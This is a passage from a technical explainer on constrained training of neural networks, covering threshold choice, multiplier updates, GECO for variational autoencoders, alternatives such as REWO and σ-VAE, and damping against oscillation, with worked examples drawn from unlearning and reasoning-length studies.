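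Choi and colleagues make this argument for unlearning. In their method, the multiplier falls while the loss on the unwanted text stays above the required minimum. When the multiplier reaches zero, the updates that cause forgetting stop.

The constraint was tested on a one-billion-parameter model that had been trained on facts about invented authors and then had to forget 1% of that data. Each method was tuned, where possible, until the model's answers about the forgotten authors had almost no overlap with the correct ones. A combined score measured how much the model retained about the other invented authors, real authors and the world. Adding the constraint to three existing methods raised this score by between 2.4 and 4.5 points out of 100. The full SAUL method scored 72.8, compared with 57.3 when the constraint was removed. Most of that difference came from questions about real authors,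 where accuracy was 71.4% with the constraint and 41.4% without it.

These comparisons support stopping once the model has forgotten enough, but they do not settle whether to constrain the forget side or the retain side. Choi and colleagues also ran the retain-side method of Entesari and colleagues, which scored 66.2 and forgot less, but the two methods differ in many ways besides the constraint.

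When several things need limits, each can have its own threshold. Khalafi and colleagues removed three memorised photographs from a face generator, with a separate constraint for each. The multipliers grew larger for the photographs that were harder to forget. At the same level of forgetting, the model stayed closer to its original behaviour than one trained with equal fixed weights.

Requiring a minimum distance makes the feasible region non-convex, because the region is everything outside a boundary. Khalafi and colleagues prove that the duality gap is still zero if training can choose any suitable distribution, so the multiplier method remains justified in that idealised setting.

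### Absolute limits

The simplest threshold is a number in the units of the constrained quantity. This works best when the units mean something outside the training run. For example, requiring that 95% of database queries run makes sense for any model and dataset.

Losses rarely have such units. *Efficient Iterative Amortized Inference for Learning Symmetric and Disentangled Multi-Object Representations* (Emami, He and colleagues, 2021) used GECO to train a model that separates a picture into its objects. The paper set the reconstruction threshold to −61,000 for CLEVR6 (rendered scenes with up to six objects) and to −4,500 for Tetrominoes (small pictures of block shapes).

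The gap between the two thresholds is a poor measure of how accurate the reconstructions had to be. The likelihood adds up a term for every pixel, so larger images give larger totals. Emami and colleagues also assumed pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 for CLEVR6 and 0.3 for Tetrominoes. A Gaussian likelihood divides the squared error by twice the noise variance, so tripling the standard deviation makes the same error count one-ninth as much. The two datasets also used different likelihood formulas. A developer moving to a third dataset could not have worked out the right threshold from these two. Average squared error per pixel would have carried over better, though an acceptable error on plain blocks might still be too large for detailed scenes.

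One of the benchmarks Choi and colleagues used tests hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity with four-way multiple-choice questions, so a model that has forgotten all of it should score about 25%. That score was a natural target, but their constraint applied to a training loss, so they searched for the loss threshold that brought accuracy down to that level and chose 0.0015. They used thresholds of 10 for the invented authors, 40 for news articles, and 55 for the Harry Potter books.

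Much of that range reflects different loss scales. Still, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the best threshold may depend on the dataset, the model's size, how much it must forget and the evaluation metric. A threshold chosen this way is a tuned setting, much like a penalty weight, whereas a developer could explain the 25% to someone else.

### Limits relative to the starting model

A developer can avoid some of these problems by measuring the starting model first. Entesari and colleagues suggest the rule

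ε = (1 + α)R₀

where R₀ is the starting model's reference loss and α is the fraction by which the loss may rise. If someone multiplies the loss by ten, R₀ and ε both grow tenfold and the limit keeps its meaning.

The rule also guarantees a feasible constraint, since the starting model satisfies it with slack whenever α and R₀ are positive. As before, this slack ensures that an optimal multiplier exists if the problem is convex.

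Suppose a language model starts with a loss of 2.00 nats per token. A token is a word or part of a word, and a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. With α = 1%, the threshold is 2.02. Perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, can then rise from 7.39 to 7.54, so the model can give each reference token about 2% less probability on average. Over a response of 100 tokens, these reductions compound, and the probability of the whole response can fall by a factor of about 7.

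A small increase in average loss can still be harmful. An increase of 0.02 nats could come from an extra 0.02 nats on every token or an extra 10 nats on one token in 500. In the second case, the model would have almost lost the ability to produce certain words.

A percentage allowance also works poorly when the starting loss is close to zero or negative. If a model has memorised the reference data and starts with a loss of 0.05, a 1% allowance permits a rise of only 0.0005. Losses based on probability densities, like those in image models, can be negative. With R₀ = −100 and α = 1%, the formula gives a threshold of −101, which is stricter than the starting value. A fixed allowance, such as ε = R₀ + 0.02, avoids both problems, but the right size for it again depends on the loss's units.

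The starting model should also stay the same across training rounds. If each version is allowed a loss 1% higher than the last, ten versions can raise the loss from 2.00 to 2.21, which increases perplexity by about 23%.

### Detecting a rise of 0.02

Training usually estimates the reference loss from one small batch of examples at a time, and batches vary in difficulty. If the average loss of a batch has a standard deviation of 0.05, which is two and a half times the allowance of 0.02, a single batch gives little evidence of whether the constraint is violated.

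Averaging the loss over n independent batches divides the noise by √n. The table gives the chance that the average falls below the 2.02 threshold when the true loss is above it, assuming normally distributed noise.

| Batches averaged | Standard error | True loss 2.04 looks feasible | True loss 2.03 looks feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 34% | 42% |
| 25 | 0.01 | 2% | 16% |
| 100 | 0.005 | less than 0.01% | 2% |

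Detecting an excess of 0.02 with reasonable confidence therefore takes about 25 batches, and detecting an excess of 0.01 takes about 100, because halving the excess quadruples the number of batches needed. By the same calculation, the starting model, with a true loss of 2.00, would falsely appear to break the limit on 34% of single batches.

A running average is the usual remedy. Emami and colleagues keep 99% of the old average at each step and add 1% of the new measurement. If the batches are independent and the true loss is steady, this is about as precise as averaging 199 batches, with a standard error of 0.0035 here. The drawback is that after a sudden rise in the loss, the average takes about 100 steps to cover 63% of the change.

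Where possible, a better remedy is to compare the component with the starting model on the same batch. A hard batch raises both losses, so much of the noise cancels. If the two losses have a correlation of 0.99 and equal noise, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.007, and one batch is enough to detect an excess of 0.02. Because the reference data and the starting model are fixed, the developer can compute the starting model's loss on each example once and store it. The correlation will fall as the component changes during training, so less of the noise will cancel.

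### Constraint-Rectified Training

Wu and colleagues make this kind of comparison with accuracy. They wanted language models to write shorter chains of thought, the reasoning a model produces before its answer. Their first formulation minimised length under a fixed accuracy threshold, but they found it impractical to choose the threshold in advance. The model could hardly shorten its reasoning if the threshold was too high, and training could cut reasoning the model needed if it was too low.

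They replaced the fixed number with the accuracy of the frozen starting model minus a small tolerance. Each step of stage one then works as follows:

1. The current model and the starting model answer the same batch of questions.
2. If the current model's accuracy is below the starting model's by more than the tolerance plus a small margin, the update raises accuracy.
3. Otherwise, the update shortens the reasoning.

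The method uses no multiplier. Wu and colleagues report that a multiplier needed careful tuning, and that poor tuning made training oscillate or become too cautious. Stage two begins once the responses stop getting shorter. It maximises accuracy while limiting response length to the stage-one model's length plus another tolerance. Because this limit is also relative, the model already satisfies it when stage two begins.

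They trained two models on school and competition mathematics. DeepSeek-1.5B has 1.5 billion parameters and Qwen3-4B has 4 billion.

| Model and tests | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B, two tests similar to the training data | 84.8% | 85.4% | 3,428 | 2,499 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B, four other mathematics tests | 50.8% | 52.4% | 9,895 | 8,786 |
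| Qwen3-4B, all six tests | 65.8% | 63.0% | 2,473 | 1,361 |

The smaller model kept its accuracy and wrote 27% less on the tests that resembled its training data. Qwen3-4B wrote 45% less but lost 2.8 points of accuracy. It lost 2.0 and 2.7 points even on the two tests closest to the training data, so unfamiliar questions cannot fully explain the drop. Wu and colleagues do not report the tolerance they used, so readers cannot tell whether Qwen3-4B's loss of accuracy exceeded it.

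For DeepSeek-1.5B, they also compared switching with an ordinary multiplier method. On the two familiar tests, stage one alone reached 84.5% accuracy with 2,550 tokens, while the multiplier method reached 82.3% with 2,461. This result favours switching, but it is a single comparison, and a better-tuned multiplier might have done better.

The accuracy limit applied to the average, which hid many changes on individual problems. On a test of school arithmetic, DeepSeek-1.5B became less accurate on 20% of the problems where its responses became shorter, and more accurate on 24% of them.

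Wu and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid fragile threshold tuning. It removes the need to guess an absolute accuracy, which helps because the right figure differs between models and question sets. But someone still has to choose the tolerances, and the results for Qwen3-4B show why their values should be public.

### Thresholds that nothing can meet

A threshold can be infeasible, meaning no setting of the component satisfies it. This can happen when the developer copies an absolute limit from an easier dataset or sets two limits that conflict.

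When this happens, training continues without a clear error. Suppose the reference loss in the earlier example cannot go below 0.3, so that R = 0.3 + x², and the threshold is still 0.25. Every x violates the constraint, so the multiplier λ rises at every update. For a given λ, the best x is 2/λ. When λ reaches 10, the reward is 0.8 and the loss is 0.34. When λ reaches 100, the reward is 0.08 and the loss is 0.3004. The reward has fallen by 90% for a small improvement in the loss, which is still above the threshold.

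Khalafi and colleagues list signs that a diffusion model cannot reach its unlearning target: the constraint violation persists, the multipliers level off or oscillate, stricter thresholds stop improving unlearning, or image quality falls too far. They expect trouble when the thresholds are aggressive, when the wanted and unwanted concepts are closely entangled, or when training can adjust only a small part of the model. Their theory gives a more precise criterion for the reverse-KL version, which is infeasible or has only a degenerate solution if the optimal multipliers sum to 1 or more.

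Some of these signs can have other causes. For example, a badly tuned multiplier can oscillate even when the threshold is feasible. A direct check is to train the component on the reference loss alone. If the loss stays above the threshold, the threshold is probably too strict for that component and training method.

If the starting model satisfies every relative limit, at least one model meets them all, however many there are. Making forgetting the constraint instead removes that guarantee, because the starting model has already learned the unwanted text and so violates the constraint. Khalafi and colleagues have to assume that some model meets all their separation constraints.

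If a threshold turns out to be infeasible, the developer can raise it by hand or let training relax it. One way to relax it is to add an allowance s, which cannot be negative, and charge for using it:

maximise D − cs subject to R ≤ ε + s

Here c is the penalty for each unit of extra reference loss. In a convex problem, this penalty has the same effect as capping the multiplier at c. With a cap of 10, the solution to the infeasible example is x = 0.2, with a reward of 0.8 and a loss of 0.34. The same cap doesn't affect the original, feasible example, because the multiplier there was only 4. A cap of 2 would be too low for that example and would let the loss rise from 0.25 to 1.

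When there are several limits, a quadratic penalty on the allowance, cs²/2, is gentler because each further increase in an allowance adds a larger penalty. But it loosens every limit with a positive multiplier, including those the component could have met. With c = 100, the feasible threshold of 0.25 rises to about 0.29.

In either case, the right value of c depends on the reward's scale, as a penalty weight does, so a developer who relaxes a threshold still has to choose something like a weight. That may be acceptable if the limit was partly a guess. If the limit is a real requirement, the component has failed to meet it, and the developer needs a more capable component or better training rather than a higher threshold.

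## Updating the multiplier during training: the GECO algorithm

Once a developer has set a feasible threshold, training has to find the multiplier that enforces it. The simplest method is primal-dual training, which alternates between two updates. One moves the component's parameters a small step in the direction that raises the Lagrangian, D − λ(R − ε). The other changes the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + b(R − ε))

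Here b is the multiplier's step size. The multiplier rises in proportion to any constraint violation and falls in proportion to any slack, and the max keeps it from going below zero. Researchers who minimise a loss instead of maximising a reward flip the signs, so they call the two updates descent on the parameters and ascent on the multiplier.

### Eight steps by hand

In the earlier example, the reward is 4x, the reference loss is x² and the threshold is 0.25, so the solution is x = 0.5 with a multiplier of 4. The slope of the Lagrangian is 4 − 2λx. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter update is

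x ← x + 0.1(4 − 2λx)

If b is 2 and both x and λ start at zero, the first update moves x to 0.4, where the loss is 0.16. That is below the threshold, so the second update would make λ negative, and clipping keeps it at zero. At the next step, x reaches 0.8 and the loss is 0.64. The loss now exceeds the threshold by 0.39, which raises λ to 0.78, but this is too small to make x decrease.

| Step | x | Reference loss | Multiplier |
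|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 1.16 | 2.59 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 3.78 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 4.06 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 4.09 |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 4.08 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 4.06 |

The loss peaks at more than four times the threshold because the multiplier starts at zero and grows gradually. The multiplier then overshoots. It passes 4 at step 5, but the loss is still too high, so the multiplier keeps rising and pushes x slightly below 0.5. By step 20, x and the multiplier are both within 0.01 of the solution.

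The overshoot depends on the step size b. With b = 0.2, the loss climbs to 2.88 before it starts to fall. With b = 10, it peaks at only 0.64, but the multiplier reaches 4.72 and x drops to 0.43 before recovering. A large b also amplifies noise. If the measured loss varies by 0.05 from batch to batch, that noise changes the multiplier by 0.5 at every update when b = 10.

Degrave and Korshunova compare the multiplier to the energy in an oscillating system. When the component gets back within the limit, the multiplier is still large and keeps pushing the component down until enough slack has accumulated to shrink the multiplier. The swings die out in this example but not in the cosine example, where training needs some form of damping.

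### Variational autoencoders

GECO, short for Generalized ELBO with Constrained Optimization, is probably the best-known use of a learned multiplier in deep learning outside reinforcement learning. It was designed for variational autoencoders (VAEs).

A VAE is an autoencoder whose codes are partly random. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in an image's code, and training draws the number at random from that bell curve before the decoder rebuilds the image. The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the image and the rebuilt version. The KL divergence compares the bell curves with a fixed prior, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one number in the code, it is

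½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The KL divergence is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case that number in the code contains no information about the image. A mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 give a divergence of 2.3 nats. Keeping the codes close to the prior lets a developer make new images by drawing a random code from the prior and decoding it.

The standard training objective is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the image minus the KL divergence. Raising the ELBO raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood, which is the log-probability that the whole model assigns to the image.

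A β-VAE multiplies the KL divergence by a fixed weight, β. Raising β gives simpler codes that stay closer to the prior, but it blurs the reconstructions. This is again the penalty method, with the weight on the KL divergence instead of the reconstruction error.

Rezende and Viola (2018), in *Taming VAEs*, found that reconstructions do not change smoothly with β. As they raised β in a small simulation, the reconstructions of neighbouring groups of data points merged, and the slope of the error changed suddenly at each merger. The error's response to β in one range therefore doesn't reliably predict its response in the next.

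### GECO line by line

Rezende and Viola turned the reconstruction error into a constraint:

minimise the KL divergence subject to |x − g(z)|² − κ² ≤ 0, on average

In this formula, x is an image, z is its code, g(z) is the rebuilt image and κ (kappa) is the tolerance. If the error is averaged over pixels and brightness runs from 0 to 1, κ = 0.1 allows a typical error of a tenth of the brightness range.

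Write C for the left-hand side of the constraint. The Lagrangian is the KL divergence plus λC. Dividing it by λ leaves the reconstruction error plus 1/λ times the KL divergence (and a constant), so λ is 1/β. Training goes as follows:

1. Set λ to 1.
2. Encode a batch of images, draw a code for each and decode it.
3. Average |x − g(z)|² − κ² over the batch.
4. Update the moving average C, keeping 99% of its old value and adding 1% of the new measurement. (On the first batch, C is just the measurement.)
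5. Move the parameters of the encoder and decoder one step down the gradient of the Lagrangian.
6. Multiply λ by exp(νC), where ν (nu) is a small step size.
7. Return to step 2.

Step 4 uses the same running average as Emami and colleagues, with the same lag. The gradient in step 5 comes from the current batch alone, which avoids differentiating through all the earlier batches.

Step 6 is the main difference from plain primal-dual training. The exponential is always positive, so λ stays positive without clipping. A given violation also changes λ by the same factor, however large λ is. With ν = 1 and C = 0.1, for example, λ grows by 10.5% whether it was 1 or 100. This is useful when the right value of λ could be anywhere within several orders of magnitude.

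Rezende and Viola illustrate the two phases of a run with a model that learned to draw rotated handwritten digits. For roughly the first 10,000 steps, the reconstruction constraint dominated and β stayed below 1. Once the error, and then its moving average, had fallen below the threshold, β began to grow. From then on, training mostly simplified the codes while keeping the error below the threshold.

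Rezende and Viola also tried constraints on quantities other than pixel error. One limited the error in the features that an image classifier computes, and another set a minimum accuracy for a digit classifier run on the reconstructions. That accuracy is close to a downstream reward, although here it is the constraint rather than the objective.

### The original experiments

Rezende and Viola tested ConvDraw, which builds up an image in stages, and VAE+NVP, which has a more flexible encoder whose codes need not follow a simple bell curve. They trained both on faces, small photographs and several sets of handwritten digits, with κ set to 0.06, 0.08, 0.1, 0.125 and 0.175. For comparison, they trained the same models on the plain ELBO and with one hand-made schedule for β.

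The models trained on the plain ELBO always reconstructed images more accurately than those trained with GECO, but their KL divergence was sometimes orders of magnitude higher. Much of the extra accuracy was too fine for people to see, and GECO let the researchers give it up in exchange for simpler codes.

In one experiment, Rezende and Viola trained a ConvDraw model on the plain ELBO and reached a mean squared error of 0.00029 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They then trained the same architecture with GECO, setting the threshold to that error. The GECO model reached it with a lower average KL divergence.

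The constraint can't have made a better solution available. A model that maximised the ELBO would have the lowest KL divergence of any model with the same error or less, for the same reason that maximising D − λR always solves some constrained problem. The plain run must have stopped short of its optimum, and GECO followed a better training path, perhaps because it fits the images first and simplifies the codes afterwards. A good schedule for β might work just as well.

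"Taming VAEs" also reports the marginal KL, which compares the prior with the encoder's output averaged over all images. When it is high, the prior has "holes", regions where the encoder puts no image. The decoder has not been trained on codes from these regions, so it turns them into poor pictures. For VAE+NVP, GECO lowered the marginal KL from 725.2 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 182.5 to 10.3 on Color-MNIST, a set of coloured digits.

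Those reductions are about 94%, but they don't isolate the algorithm's effect. The models trained with GECO also had larger reconstruction errors, and accepting more error lets any method simplify the codes. Rezende and Viola did not compare them with models trained with a fixed β tuned to reach the same error, which a developer choosing between the two methods would want to see. They judged the generated pictures by eye, reported no repeated runs, and did not use the codes in a larger system.

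### GECO against a tuned weight

van Rozendaal, Sautière and Cohen (2020), in *Lossy Compression with Distortion Constrained Optimization*, made the missing comparison for image compression. Their objective was the number of bits per pixel, and their constraint was a limit on the mean squared error, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 255.

Van Rozendaal and colleagues first trained models with eight fixed values of β. They then took the error that each model had reached and trained a new model with that error as its threshold. The two sets of models compressed about equally well. Above 0.4 bits per pixel, the fixed-weight models did slightly better, which the researchers attribute to having tuned the other training settings for those models.

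GECO reached the requested error in one run, though it did not find better models. In a separate test with thresholds from 60 to 300, every model whose threshold was achievable ended within one point of it. When van Rozendaal and colleagues halved the size of the code and kept the old values of β, the smaller models had very different errors from the originals, so comparing the two designs required a whole curve for each. With thresholds, both designs ended at nearly the same error, so comparing their bit rates was enough.

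This took some changes to the algorithm. The most important was to start λ at its cap of 1,000 instead of at 1, so that training focused on reconstruction from the beginning. They found this essential for good performance. Starting the multiplier high would also have avoided most of the early violation in the hand-worked example.

They also divided the error by the threshold, so the constraint became error/threshold − 1. Without this step, the best settings differed between thresholds because C depended on the size of the threshold. In the original formula, an error 10% over the limit gives C = 0.0031 when κ is 0.175 but only 0.00036 when κ is 0.06, so λ responds more than eight times as slowly to the stricter limit. After the division, C is 0.1 in both cases. The division also keeps the multiplier's step size the same when the units of the loss change.

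A simpler alternative is to put a fixed weight on any error above the threshold. In tests, this often failed to bring the error down to the threshold and compressed worse than adjusting the multiplier during training. The best weight also varied with the threshold.

### A multiplier that never reaches zero

When a constraint has slack at the solution, its multiplier should be exactly zero. Degrave and Korshunova call an exponential multiplier a bad idea because multiplying a positive number by a positive factor never gives zero.

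The remaining value of λ is usually negligible. Suppose again that something else in the system keeps x at 0.3 in the earlier example, which leaves slack of 0.16, and that λ starts at 4. With a step size of 2, the plain update subtracts 0.32 from λ each time, so λ reaches zero in 13 steps. GECO's update, with the same step size and ignoring the moving average, multiplies λ by 0.73 each time. After 13 steps λ is 0.06, and after 50 it is below one millionth.

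Slow recovery is the bigger problem. If x then becomes free to move and the loss exceeds the threshold by 0.16 at each step, the plain multiplier climbs from zero back to 4 in 13 steps. GECO's multiplier takes 50 because it has to undo all the shrinking. Setting a minimum value for λ limits the delay. *Dynamic Narrowing of VAE Bottlenecks Using GECO and L0 Regularization* (De Boom, Wauthier et al., 2020) kept λ between 0.00001 and 5. With that minimum, recovery in this example would take about 40 steps, and with a minimum of 0.01 it would take about 19.

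The objection also matters less for autoencoders than for other systems. If λ were zero, only the KL divergence would remain, and the encoder would minimise it by ignoring the image. Any threshold strict enough to require a recognisable picture therefore needs a positive multiplier. In a system like the French-English-German relay, training for good German might sometimes produce good English without any penalty on the reference loss, so clipping the multiplier at zero is safer.

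### The likelihood bound

Klushyn, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Hierarchical Priors in VAEs*, raise a different objection, which is that GECO usually stops optimising the ELBO. If the reconstruction error is the decoder's negative log-probability, GECO in effect maximises

log-probability of the image − β × KL divergence

At β = 1, this objective is the ELBO. When β is above 1, the objective subtracts more than the ELBO does, so it is still a lower bound on the log-likelihood, but a looser one. When β is below 1, it subtracts less and can exceed the log-likelihood, so increasing the objective guarantees nothing about the probability the model assigns to the data.

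Their replacement, REWO, starts with a very small β and trains only for reconstruction until the error is below the threshold. After that, it lowers β whenever the constraint is violated, as GECO does. When the constraint is satisfied, it moves β towards 1 and stops there.

This amounts to a different constrained problem, which is to maximize the ELBO while keeping the reconstruction error at or below the threshold. The total weight on the reconstruction error is then 1 plus a multiplier, and the multiplier can go to zero when the error is below the threshold. The error can therefore end up well below the threshold, whereas in GECO's problem it should end up at the threshold.

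Klushyn and colleagues compared the two algorithms on the same model with the same κ. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on test images (lower is better).

| Images | REWO | GECO |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (dynamic MNIST) | 78.88 | 95.01 |
| Handwritten digits (static MNIST) | 82.74 | 96.32 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 225.37 | 234.73 |
| Characters from many alphabets (Omniglot) | 101.78 | 108.97 |

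REWO has an advantage in this test because it finishes by optimising a bound on the quantity in the table. A second test used 15,000 small pictures of a pendulum. A simple regression predicted the pendulum's angle from the codes with an error of 0.054 for REWO, 0.53 for GECO, and 0.20 and 0.31 for two preset β schedules. This is stronger evidence against GECO because this error has no direct link to the ELBO, but the data are artificial and the model had an unusual two-level prior.

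How much the objection matters depends on the purpose. A developer who needs accurate probabilities should care whether β ends at 1. In a system like the relay, there is no bound to lose, because the downstream reward is not a likelihood.

Other researchers choose the threshold so that training returns to β = 1. *GENESIS-v2* and similar models, which split a picture into its objects, are often trained with GECO. For these models, *Towards Improving the Generation Quality of Autoregressive Slot VAEs* (2022) suggests, as a rule of thumb, a threshold that training reaches after about 20% of its steps. The multiplier then has time to decay to 1, and the rest of the run maximises a valid ELBO. To speed up the decay, the paper multiplies λ's step size by ten once the error is low enough. This works as a training schedule, but a threshold chosen this way no longer expresses how accurate the reconstructions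 need to be.

### When the threshold is too strict

GECO can make codes either simpler or more complicated than the plain ELBO does. *GENESIS* (2019) adopted it because the ELBO emphasized reconstruction so much that the codes drifted from the prior, which spoiled newly generated scenes. *Unsupervised Object Learning via Common Fate* (2021), however, reports that the successor model, GENESIS-v2, generated poor scenes with GECO. The most likely cause is that GECO keeps lowering the weight on the KL divergence while the reconstructions miss their target. Training on the ordinary VAE objective improved the scenes, but the model then failed to separate the objects.

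The two reports are consistent. A loose threshold leads to a small λ, which gives the KL divergence more weight than it has in the ELBO, and a strict threshold has the opposite effect. If the reconstruction error is the decoder's negative log-probability, a developer can tell which is happening by checking whether λ ends below or above 1.

De Boom and colleagues show how the error limit affects the code. They used GECO while switching off as many numbers in the code as the limit allowed. On handwritten digits, starting with 32 numbers, a squared-error limit of 3 left 27 in use and a limit of 30 left only 2. At the looser limit, one reconstructed 7 looked more like a 1. Late in another run, training got stuck in a loop. Switching off one more number pushed the error over the limit, so λ rose and the number came back on.

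### Learning the decoder's noise instead

Some of GECO's rivals remove the weight without adding a threshold. Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020), in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders*, start from the Gaussian likelihood. Because it divides the squared error by twice the noise variance, σ², choosing β by hand amounts to choosing that variance by hand. Their σ-VAE learns one variance for all pixels. For an image made of N numbers, it minimises

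N ln σ + (N/2σ²) × mean squared error + KL divergence

The first term stops the model from reducing its loss by assuming very large noise. For any given decoder, the best σ² is the mean squared error, which training can compute from each batch. Substituting that value into the formula leaves (N/2) ln(mean squared error) plus the KL divergence and a constant. Multiplying the error by ten only adds another constant, so rescaling does not change the balance between error and KL divergence in the σ-VAE, as it would with a fixed weight. On a 28-by-28 colour image, which has 2,352 numbers, cutting the squared error by 1% offsets an increase of about 12 nats in KL divergence, whatever the size of the error.

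Rybkin and colleagues compared it with five fixed weights on photographs of house numbers. The table shows the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much generated pictures differ from real ones, so lower is better.

| Model | β | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 0.001 | 44.54 |
| Fixed weight | 0.01 | 27.93 |
| Fixed weight | 0.1 | 28.3 |
| Fixed weight | 1 | 70.39 |
| Fixed weight | 10 | 219.3 |
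| σ-VAE | 0.006 (learned) | 22.25 |

The learned value is close to the best of the five, and finding it took one run. On faces and robot videos, the advantage over a tuned β was much smaller. On CIFAR-10, the version that learns σ by gradient descent scored 116.1, worse than the tuned weight's 103, while the version that computes σ directly scored 101.4.

Learning the variance can cause problems. Rezende and Viola prove that in a model with unlimited capacity, the learned variance shrinks to zero. Rybkin and colleagues found that learning a single shared variance was stable in their experiments, but learning a separate variance for each pixel was numerically unstable and produced poor images. They suggest that the model concentrates on the pixels it can predict well.

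Unlike GECO, the σ-VAE has no setting for how accurate the reconstructions must be. It suits a developer who wants a good generative model and has no particular accuracy in mind, but it can't replace a constraint when the reconstructions must meet a required accuracy.

*ControlVAE* (2020) also uses a target, but for the KL divergence. A feedback controller, like a car's cruise control, raises β when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below. This suits cases where the requirement is on the size of the code, such as a fixed information budget, but it sets no limit on the reconstruction error.

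### Who uses GECO now

*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, November 2026) uses GECO in a system close to the general form of the problem. The system plans the motion of a robot arm. Its autoencoder compresses ten numbers, the arm's seven joint angles and the position of its hand, into a code of seven numbers, and the planner searches for a path among these codes. If the decoder is inaccurate, the real arm won't follow the planned path. Ravula and Ramesh chose GECO because neither the ELBO nor a β-VAE guarantees accurate enough reconstructions.

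They set the limit on the mean squared error to 0.0008. They had rescaled each input to a standard deviation of 1, so this limit allowed a typical error of about 3% of a standard deviation. They counted only the error above the limit, so once the error fell below it, the parameter updates reduced only the KL divergence. They chose which saved version of the autoencoder to keep by measuring how well the planner worked with each one.

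Researchers also use GECO to make experiments fair. With a fixed β, changing the reconstruction loss also changes how much information the codes hold. To study how different losses affect the codes, Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents*, used GECO to hold the KL divergence at set values between 20 and 140 and compared the losses at each one. *Latent Matters* (2026) applies the reconstruction constraint to models of sequences, where preset schedules for β often failed to give the intended balance.

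Fixed weights are still standard in latent diffusion for image generation, the largest application of VAEs. A diffusion model learns to produce codes, and a VAE's decoder turns them into pictures. According to *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (2026), most of these systems protect the reconstructions by setting β to a tiny value such as 0.000001, which leaves almost no randomness in the codes. Every autoencoder in the survey *Diffusing in the Right Space* (2026) also has a β of 0.000001.

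*SpeeDiff* (2026) tried weights from 0 to 0.0001 and found that the choice strongly affected the pictures the diffusion model went on to produce. The best weight was 0.00001, ten times the usual value. It raised the typical standard deviation of a number in the code from about 0.001 at the usual weight to about 0.03.

A threshold would not obviously have helped, because the aim was to produce the best possible pictures rather than to meet a fixed requirement. A sweep over thresholds would have taken as much compute as the sweep over weights, although the best threshold might have been easier to reuse with a different reconstruction loss.

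## Stopping the multiplier from oscillating

The plain multiplier update settled within 20 steps with reward 4x and reference loss x², but it never settles on the cosine problem, where the reward is −cos x, the reference loss is sin x and the limit is 0.5. The solution to that problem is x = π/6 (about 0.52), with a multiplier of 0.577. The table shows a run from x = 0.3 with the same step sizes as before, 0.1 for x and 2 for the multiplier.

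| Step | Reference loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 11 | 0.64 | 1.01 |
| 14 | 0.55 | 1.55 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 1.52 |
| 17 | 0.34 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 28 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

The multiplier overshoots here too, by much more. At step 15 the loss is back under 0.5, but the multiplier is more than 2.5 times its correct value and keeps pushing x down. By step 20 the slack has brought the multiplier to zero. With nothing holding it back, x climbs until it breaks the limit again, and by step 28 the run is back where it was at step 7.

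In a training log, oscillation appears as regular waves in the reference loss, with the multiplier peaking just before the loss drops back under the limit. A running average can hide the violations. Over one cycle, the loss here averages 0.45, which looks feasible, but it is above the limit on about 40% of steps. Whether the final component is feasible therefore depends on when training stops. Degrave and Korshunova warn that choosing the stopping point by hand can make the plain method appear to work.

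### Damping

In *Constrained Optimization for Neural Networks*, a lecture for physicists, Pedro (2023) compares the two updates to a weight on a spring. The constraint pulls the parameters back towards the threshold, and the curvature of the Lagrangian acts as friction. In the first example, the friction at the solution is 2λ = 8, so the swings die out. In the cosine example, the Lagrangian curves downward, so the friction is negative (−1.155) and small swings grow. They stop growing here only because the multiplier can't go below zero.

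Platt and Barr proposed a remedy in the late 1980s, which Degrave and Korshunova restate in modern code. The multiplier's own update stays the same, but the parameter update replaces λ with

λ + k(R − ε)

where k is the damping coefficient. The added term depends only on the current loss. It shrinks to zero as the loss returns to the threshold and turns negative once there is slack, which cancels some of the leftover multiplier.

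The friction at the solution rises by k times the squared slope of the reference loss. In the cosine example, the friction becomes −1.155 + 0.75k, so the oscillations die out if k is above 1.54. With k = 10, the value in Degrave and Korshunova's code, the loss peaks at 0.55 and is within 0.01 of the limit by step 10.

Degrave and Korshunova say that damping changes how fast training converges but not where it ends up. They recommend the method wherever developers now add losses with fixed weights, whatever the shape of the Pareto front. Pedro used the method to train a network that corrects the output of a fast particle-physics simulation, and traced the trade-off between two losses by changing ε. Pedro's guarantee is narrower than Degrave and Korshunova's recommendation, since it covers only training that starts close enough to the solution and stays close.

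Damping can also change the solution when the constraint has slack. Suppose the reward is 4x − 10x², which peaks at x = 0.2, and the reference loss is x², which is 0.04 there. If the limit on the loss is 0.25, the multiplier goes to zero, as it should. But with k = 10, the damping term at x = 0.2 is −2.1, which rewards a higher reference loss, so x settles at about 0.25 instead of 0.2. Clipping the whole expression λ + k(R − ε) at zero fixes this.

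### The augmented Lagrangian

The clipped version is the parameter update of the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty to the ordinary one. The classical method finds the best x for the current multiplier before changing the multiplier at all, and then sets

λ ← max(0, λ + k(R − ε))

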